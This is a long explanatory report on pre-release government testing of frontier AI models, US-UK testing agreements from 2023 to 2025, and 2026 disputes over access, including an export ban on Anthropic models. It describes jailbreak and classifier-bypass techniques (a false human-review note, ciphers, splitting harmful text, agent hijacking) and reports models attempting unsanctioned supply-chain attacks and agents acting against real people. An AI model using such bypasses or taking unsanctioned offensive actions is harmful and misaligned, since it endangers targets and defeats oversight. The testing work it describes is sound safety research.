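# The White House request of September 2026 to hold new AI models back from British testers, and the US-UK testing partnership

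## How governments test AI models before release

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) noted that a British official confirmed the story the next day. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access.

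The dispute concerned pre-release testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it to customers or the public. Governments mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those in Anthropic's Mythos line and OpenAI's Astra line. The category has no sharp boundary. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, describes a working rule. AISI picked systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general abilities, and used the amount of computing that went into training as a rough guide. AISI conceded that this could miss other systems that pose risks.

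A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so even its developer may not know everything it can do. Once the model is released, anyone who finds a dangerous ability can use it. Testing before release gives the developer time to strengthen the model's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with harmful tasks) and gives the government time to prepare its own defences. Companies run their own tests, but they have a stake in the results. Governments also hold secret information about weapons and attackers, which helps them judge whether an ability that looks alarming would give a malicious person any real help.

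A good result is not a certificate of safety. AISI has said that the science is too young for that.

### What testers look for

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more on models' ability to help with cyberattacks than on any other area. A common exercise is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model working on its own must find a hidden item in a target computer system. Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish. It also found that the length of the cyber tasks models could finish unaided was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

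Biological weapons are harder to study because a direct test would be dangerous. Testers therefore use safer tasks that call for similar skills, and ask specialists whether these are good proxies. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biological software from limited published information. Some developers restrict who may have such software, and the restriction is much less effective if an agent can rebuild the software from a paper.

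Testers also attack a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody asked for. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents under AISI's supervision took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI later published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. Testing a frontier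 model is therefore somewhat hazardous in itself, and AISI tightened the security of its testing systems afterwards.

### A test from start to finish

Release dates put testers under time pressure, so AISI designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the form of the results before the model arrives, a practice it calls preregistration. It can't settle the elicitation in advance, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that get the best performance from a particular model.

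The developer then supplies a near-final version. In 2025, AISI tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If the developer keeps adjusting the model after handing it over, the findings describe a slightly different model from the one customers get. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on even earlier "proxy" models to gain time, but how similar a proxy must be to the finished model is an open question.

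The developer and the testers also have to agree on which versions the testers may use, for how long, and who may see what. To protect companies' trade secrets, AISI assigns code names to companies and to individual exercises, and limits information to named staff who need it. AISI has also asked for guarantees that developers will not log its work, since a company that recorded the test questions could learn how to do well on them.

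In the scheme AISI described in 2024, how far testing goes depends on what the earlier stages find. It starts with automated tasks. Some are sets of questions, with the answers marked by a second model against experts' grading schemes. Others give the model tools and a job that takes many steps. The runs take a few days, and the whole round takes one to two weeks, including checking the results and writing them up. If the scores suggest a worrying advance on the best earlier models, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work, reading individual successes and failures closely and devising new attacks on the safeguards. If there is a big jump in ability or an alarming finding, experts spend several weeks probing the model intensively, which is known as red-teaming.

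In red-teaming, specialists sometimes take the model through the known steps of a crime to see where it helps. At other times they give it an open-ended goal, such as making a lot of money, and watch how far it gets. The most laborious method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

On these figures, testing a model that triggered every round would take more than a month. The figures are only a guide, because they are two years old and AISI called the scheme a work in progress. Tests may now need to be longer. AISI showed in 2026 that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing during a task, so a short run with little computing can understate what a patient attacker would get from the same model.

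Testers send their findings to the developer, ideally before release. The developer may fix a safeguard, delay the launch or release the model as planned. Developers commonly publish a safety report, often called a system card, with a new model, and it may include a summary of the outside tests. AISI sometimes publishes its own account, as it did for GPT-5.5.

### What the developer has to hand over

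A test's value depends on how much access the testers have to the model. Testers who get only the version customers will use can try to break its safeguards under realistic conditions. But when it refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, they can't easily tell whether it lacks the information or its safeguards blocked the answer.

AISI therefore also asks for a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. This version shows what the model can do, and so what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed. Comparing it with the public version shows how much of the protection comes from the safeguards. Switching individual safeguards on and off helps testers find out which ones are effective. AISI also wants fine-tuning access, which lets testers train the model further on examples they choose, because extra training can reveal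 abilities that prompting alone does not.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to talk to a company's own evaluators, who know the model best, and to see the company's internal results so that it can check its own against them. In September 2025, AISI credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it in-depth access to their models, including tools and safeguard details that the companies had not made public.

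An institute that waits for the launch can test a generally available model as any customer could, but only the developer can provide the helpful-only version, the switches and the internal results.

### AISI, CAISI and the National Cyber Director

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. Its job is to test leading models before and after release, report its findings to British ministers and allied governments, and conduct and fund research on making AI safer. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. It was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, still placed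 it there in September, although the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, answered questions about it.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's agency for technical standards and measurement. CAISI evaluates models for national security risks under agreements with their developers, but it cannot license models or forbid their release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

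Formally, CAISI has about as little power as AISI. But the companies it deals with are subject to American law, and the Commerce Department also administers binding export controls. The administration used an export ban against an earlier generation of Mythos in the summer of 2026. Developers presumably consider that when deciding whether to comply with a nonbinding request from the administration.

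The September request reportedly came from a third body, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Congress created this White House office in 2021 to advise the president on cybersecurity and coordinate federal agencies. It is a policy office with no laboratory for testing models, and its founding law gives it no authority to hold back a commercial product. Its influence comes from convening companies and making requests of them. In May 2026 it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and others on a planned executive order about government review of new models, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The next month it joined the White House science office in asking OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

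The executive order that followed describes a voluntary process and rules out turning it into a licensing regime. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, an article from that month, said cooperation with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary".

### The voluntary basis of British access

British testers have seen American models early because the companies agreed to show them. The two countries' institutes have agreements with each other, but no British statute obliges a developer to hand over a model. Anthropic could therefore legally release Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without giving it to AISI, which Jones described as a first for the company. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's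 approach to AI safety. The committee wrote that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also noted that most of the firms behind the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the protection of essential services, comes closest to a change. The government tabled an AI amendment to it on 19 October, and accounts of the amendment differ a good deal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith's critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), interprets it as broad discretion to inspect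 AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would probably not give AISI access to an unreleased model. A developer could come within the law as a "critical supplier" when, for example, an energy company or a data centre uses its model, but that model would already be in use in Britain. The bill was also still before Parliament on 24 November, when the Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

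Ministers do not want a duty to submit models for testing. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials reportedly fear that AISI could lose its early access if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

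Who is right depends on whether developers would comply or stay away, and there is little evidence on this. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The EU has a general AI law and Britain does not, so the difference somewhat supports Reynolds. But a gap of four percentage points is small, and the figures cover products going on sale, so they don't show whether a company would stop giving AISI early access to its models, which it can now do without losing British customers.

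## What the United States and Britain agreed on joint testing, 2023 to 2025

No British law gives AISI access to unreleased American models, so any claim it has to that access depends largely on what the Americans had promised. Between November 2023 and September 2025 the two governments endorsed three texts that deal with testing AI models, and the US institute made separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The published wording contains no promise to show AISI a model before release and no agreement on which country should test first.

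### The Bletchley Park statement

In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with the heads of large AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain chaired the session and published the outcome as a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023).

The participants agreed that new models need rigorous assessment both before and after deployment, so the statement covers unreleased models. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments where appropriate. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the home country is the United States. The US government's role in making sure that tests happen could support a case for a US-first review, but it doesn't amount to a right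 to test first. The participants added that other governments remained responsible for protecting their citizens from models used in their countries.

The governments wrote that they "will plan to" share the outcomes of their tests with other countries where a model "will be deployed", if they can do so safely, securely and appropriately. The future tense suggests they meant to share before launch, though they set no deadline. They planned to share only results, which would not let an ally run its own tests. The companies accepted a responsibility to test their products but did not promise to hand them to anyone.

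The chair's statement can't be enforced because it isn't a treaty, and almost all of its verbs are qualified. The UK government was a little bolder in its press release, which presented the outcome as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe.

### The memorandum of April 2024

Five months later, on 1 April 2024, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two governments. Donelan told MPs in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024) that it would let the two institutes follow through on the Bletchley commitments. The US Department of Commerce wrote in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* that the institutes would "work seamlessly with each other".

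The terms are more cautious than that, at least as the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises them. It says the institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, collaborate on research and explore exchanges of staff. The only measurable item is also an intention, to perform "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model", which the institutes could have done without special access from any company. The summary doesn't mention unreleased models or who tests first.

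The institutes also intended to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts gives developers a good deal of control, because the memorandum doesn't override a company's agreement that forbids an institute to pass something on. Either government could also restrict sharing by changing its own laws or regulations and still be within the terms.

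Britain was ahead of the United States in testing that summer. Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. According to Anthropic's model card, quoted in a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, AISI had tested a near-final version and shared its results with the US institute. The post suggests that AISI probably had very shallow access, since Anthropic would presumably have mentioned anything more, and raises the concern that testers with such access could miss abilities that users would later find. Still, the American government was learning about an unreleased American model from British tests, and the US institute had no agreement with Anthropic until August.

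### The American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced a memorandum with each company in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published on the website of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The memoranda were much more concrete than anything the two governments had agreed. Each set up a framework for the US institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release, and for the two sides to research together how to measure and reduce risks.

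The announcement mentions the British institute in one sentence, about the US institute's plan to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners" at AISI. Joint feedback is hard to give without comparing findings, so the companies presumably expected some of what they showed the US institute to reach the British one. But the plan did not promise shared access, and the announcement set no order of testing.

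These agreements were not enforceable either. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as non-legally binding.

### The two joint tests of 2024

That autumn the institutes went beyond the one exercise in their memorandum and tested two unreleased models together. Anthropic released the first, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October, and OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December.

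Although the testing was joint, each institute ran its own tests and helped the other with methods and with interpreting the findings. They gave their initial findings to the developer before each model's release and published them afterwards, on 19 November for Sonnet and 18 December for o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as attacks on its safeguards. The institutes compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the second exercise, which left out the safeguards and added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models.

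The main scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets, were as follows.

| Task | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
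| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The American cyber challenges came from Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human teams had taken between two minutes and about 25 hours to solve them. In the o1 exercise, each model had ten attempts at every task, and a single success counted as solving it. AISI used 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private, which experts graded by the skill a person would need. On this scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Private tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data and can be based on particular kinds of misuse, so a second tester with its own tasks is useful.

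For the machine-learning task, the US institute asked an agent to improve the quality or speed of an existing model. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant the largest improvement humans had achieved.

Overall, o1 performed about as well as the models already on the market, except that it was better at cryptography. It solved every Cybench challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved.

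The American institute published its biology results for both models, but AISI chose not to publish its own. The American institute used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, both models scored below human experts in every category it tested except reading tables from research papers. With access to bioinformatics software, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

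The safeguards results were the least reassuring. The US institute got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases using public jailbreaks. AISI routinely got past the safeguards using public jailbreaks and some of its own. Both institutes noted that other models had the same weakness.

Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also helped the American institute with the cyber tests of o1. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

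These scores are not very reliable. AISI had only 13 apprentice-level tasks in the o1 exercise, so each task was worth nearly eight percentage points. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% at this level in the first exercise and 46% as a comparison model in the second. A different version of the model, a change in the testers' software or chance could account for the gap. The full o1 report gives o1's score as 46% in the summary of findings but 36% in the detailed results, and NIST also published 36%.

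The version of o1 that the testers received often made errors when using tools or formatting its answers, so they had to adapt their software to help it recover. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledged in the o1 report that this version also lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. The testers had only a short time with both models. They also spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so the scores may be too low. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release".

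Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing of Sonnet, and OpenAI noted in its o1 system card that the card did not include the institutes' evaluations. The tests showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model at the same time, but NIST's two summaries mention no change that either company made in response.

### New names and a new American mandate

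In 2025 both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain did so first, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The British institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

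In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. The joint tests of 2024 mostly support both statements, because the subjects they covered fit the institute's new name as well as its old one.

Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and share its research with Britain's allies, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He praised American companies for taking security seriously but said that Britain needed to scrutinise models from every country. This broader ambition gave AISI no new powers.

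The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. CAISI would keep much of the testing work. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also be the industry's main government contact for testing.

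But Lutnick also gave CAISI commercial and diplomatic work. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI was to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, represent American interests abroad, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

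The new mandate didn't conflict with the partnership as it stood. Lutnick did not mention Britain, AISI is not a regulator, and it would be odd to describe a test that Anthropic has agreed to as burdensome foreign regulation. But if Britain passed a law requiring developers to submit their models, and Washington considered it burdensome, CAISI would have the job of opposing it, even though the law would secure the access of CAISI's closest foreign partner. The mandate therefore left Britain with somewhat fewer ways to make its access more secure.

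### The faults that testers found in 2025

The technical work continued throughout this period. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the two institutes had done for them. Both companies had an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success, but they described specifically what went wrong and what they fixed.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

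CAISI at first thought the product's other defences made these flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

From May 2025, AISI tried to break the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. The testing ran in rounds, in which AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. They met about once a week through the two launches in July and August. OpenAI let the testers read the reasoning of the internal models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

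AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the vulnerabilities were configuration faults that let malicious material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and further training its classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content. By the end, AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably notice and ban a real attacker.

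Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tried to bypass the company's "constitutional classifiers", which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. They completely bypassed an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and broke harmful text into pieces that looked innocent on their own.

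Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic doesn't say which institute found which fault, so readers can't tell from its account how many CAISI would have found without AISI, or AISI without CAISI.

Both companies concluded that long collaborations could uncover more than single evaluations. The record supports this, since the joint tests of 2024 produced scores and a warning about jailbreaks, while the work of 2025 produced a list of fixes. Early access is therefore most useful to a government institute when it begins well before a launch and continues after it.

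Both institutes presented the work as a joint achievement. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's research as "completed in partnership with" AISI, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* cites the work as proof of the value of cooperation between the two countries. The companies' accounts suggest the partnership was fairly loose. The institutes had separate projects at OpenAI. Anthropic wrote of its "respective agreements" with the two institutes, and neither company described one institute as getting its access through the other.

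### The Technology Prosperity Deal

On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the two governments signed another memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Most of the deal concerns research, nuclear energy, quantum computing and trade in technology. Companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

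The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* covers the two institutes in one item, the last in its list on AI. The governments say they intend to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes would work towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards for AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities, and exchange staff.

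The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) claimed that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. "Refocuses" is easier to defend than "strengthens", because the 2024 memorandum included a joint testing exercise and a general intention to share information, and the deal's item on the partnership includes neither. One could read "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities" as covering tests of unreleased models, but the governments didn't write that, and they didn't require shared access or set an order of testing. They did write that the deal was not meant to affect existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum still stood.

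Under Section III, the deal creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend any money. Either government can leave by giving written notice, and withdrawal takes effect on an agreed date or, if they can't agree on one, after 180 days. The deal itself takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade agreement between the two countries.

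That condition mattered within three months. British officials confirmed on 15 December that the United States had suspended the deal the week before, as Michael West Media's *US suspends technology deal with Britain* (2025) reported from the Financial Times. The dispute was about trade, with Washington objecting to Britain's rules on food and industrial goods. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) also cited American concerns about British digital regulation. In a statement reported in Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025), the United States referred to Section III and said it hoped to resume work. It had apparently paused the deal for lack of progress on trade, without using the formal exit.

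Talks restarted in February 2026, but in late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial, with no agreement on Britain's digital services tax or its online safety rules. The suspension probably changed little for model testing, because the deal had added little and the 2024 memorandum did not depend on it. But it showed that Washington was willing to hold up technical cooperation with Britain to win concessions on unrelated issues.

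### Commitments and habits at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, the firmest written arrangements were between governments and companies. The US institute had memoranda with two developers that covered unreleased models, and AISI had voluntary agreements with the same two. The two governments had stated in writing that they intended to share information, subject to law and contracts, and they planned to develop common methods and exchange staff.

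The most useful parts of the partnership were informal practices. No published text required the institutes to test the same unreleased model in the same weeks or to compare findings before a launch, and no intergovernmental text entitled AISI to months of access to OpenAI's prototypes. The order of testing was also informal, and it varied. AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed its results to the Americans, the two institutes tested the upgraded version in parallel, and in 2025 they sometimes worked on different problems.

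These habits were useful because the companies got expert help with their safeguards and each government learned things it might have missed alone. But they could be dropped without notice. If the White House wanted American testers to go first, it only had to persuade the companies, without withdrawing from or renegotiating any of these agreements.

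## How Washington began to decide who gets new models, January to August 2026

At the start of 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use their newest models. By the end of August, the government had imposed a legally binding bar that kept foreigners from using two Anthropic models for 18 days. It had also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 and drawn up a review procedure that it did not plan to publish, but neither the request nor the procedure had legal force.

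### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic imposed the first restriction voluntarily. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to a small group of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. These partners use the model for defence, mostly by finding and repairing flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic chose the partners itself, as OpenAI did for Daybreak, a similar programme for its own cybersecurity model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the later Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

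Financial authorities have particular reason to worry about such a tool because banks depend on one another's payments and use much of the same software. An attacker who found one unknown flaw might disrupt many of them at once. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that by early June financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier models and a growing list of financial firms had access to Mythos. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, warned at the time that open models, which anyone can download and run, might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. If so, limiting Mythos to selected partners would give defenders a head start of a few months at most.

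### CAISI's agreements and the June executive order

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. It had already renegotiated its older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from across the government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The announcement doesn't specify how long a test lasts. Unlike the 2024 announcement, it doesn't mention AISI.

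On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave security agencies the lead role in reviewing new models. The administration had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

| Body | Role under the order |
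|---|---|
| Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework with developers |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| ONCD | Advises on which models to cover, and conveys the White House chief of staff's views on the test and framework |
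| NIST, CAISI's parent body | Conveys the Commerce Department's views on the test and framework |

Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the US government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early access. The government's access would come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", and would start well before a public launch.

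The order doesn't mention foreign governments or make clear whether giving a model to AISI for testing counts as releasing it. But officials who wanted American testers to go first could now cite a presidential order, though not as a legal requirement, because the framework is voluntary.

### The export ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Lutnick requiring a Commerce Department licence before any foreign national could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report.

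Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. The Anthropic letter was far broader. It covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export".

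Its legal basis was uncertain. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

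The law firm Mayer Brown saw several difficulties with the order. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The firm also found a rule about military intelligence in particular countries an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners. It accepted, however, that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

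These doubts did little to weaken the order in practice. Anthropic announced that evening that it would comply.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

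Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the ban denied them. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also urged the government to drop the restrictions.

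The government had a better argument than the Amazon report alone suggests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, and Fable's safeguards keep Mythos-level abilities from the general public, so any bypass deserves attention. But no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and the Amazon technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, according to Anthropic. A worldwide ban therefore looks disproportionate, at least on the public evidence.

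Some commentators suspected that Anthropic's other dispute with the administration played a part. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling it out. The suspicion was hard to dispel because the government did not publish the letter or its reasons.

### Who lost access

Lutnick's order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

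British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had built into their work, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. At the G7 summit that week, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former central banker, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the "model risk" of relying on one provider for critical infrastructure.

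AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, alongside the US government. The ban came after that work, so it did not stop AISI from testing this model before release. AISI probably lost access for the rest of June, since the reported terms made no exception for allied governments. But reports of Britain's lobbying don't mention the institute, and a testing arrangement might have worked differently from a customer's account. AISI was testing Mythos 5 again in July (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

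### The terms on which the ban ended

The department relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained banned. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported that Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with the company. As a cabinet secretary, he formally controlled the list of approved organisations for the next four days, and he reserved the right to change it at any time.

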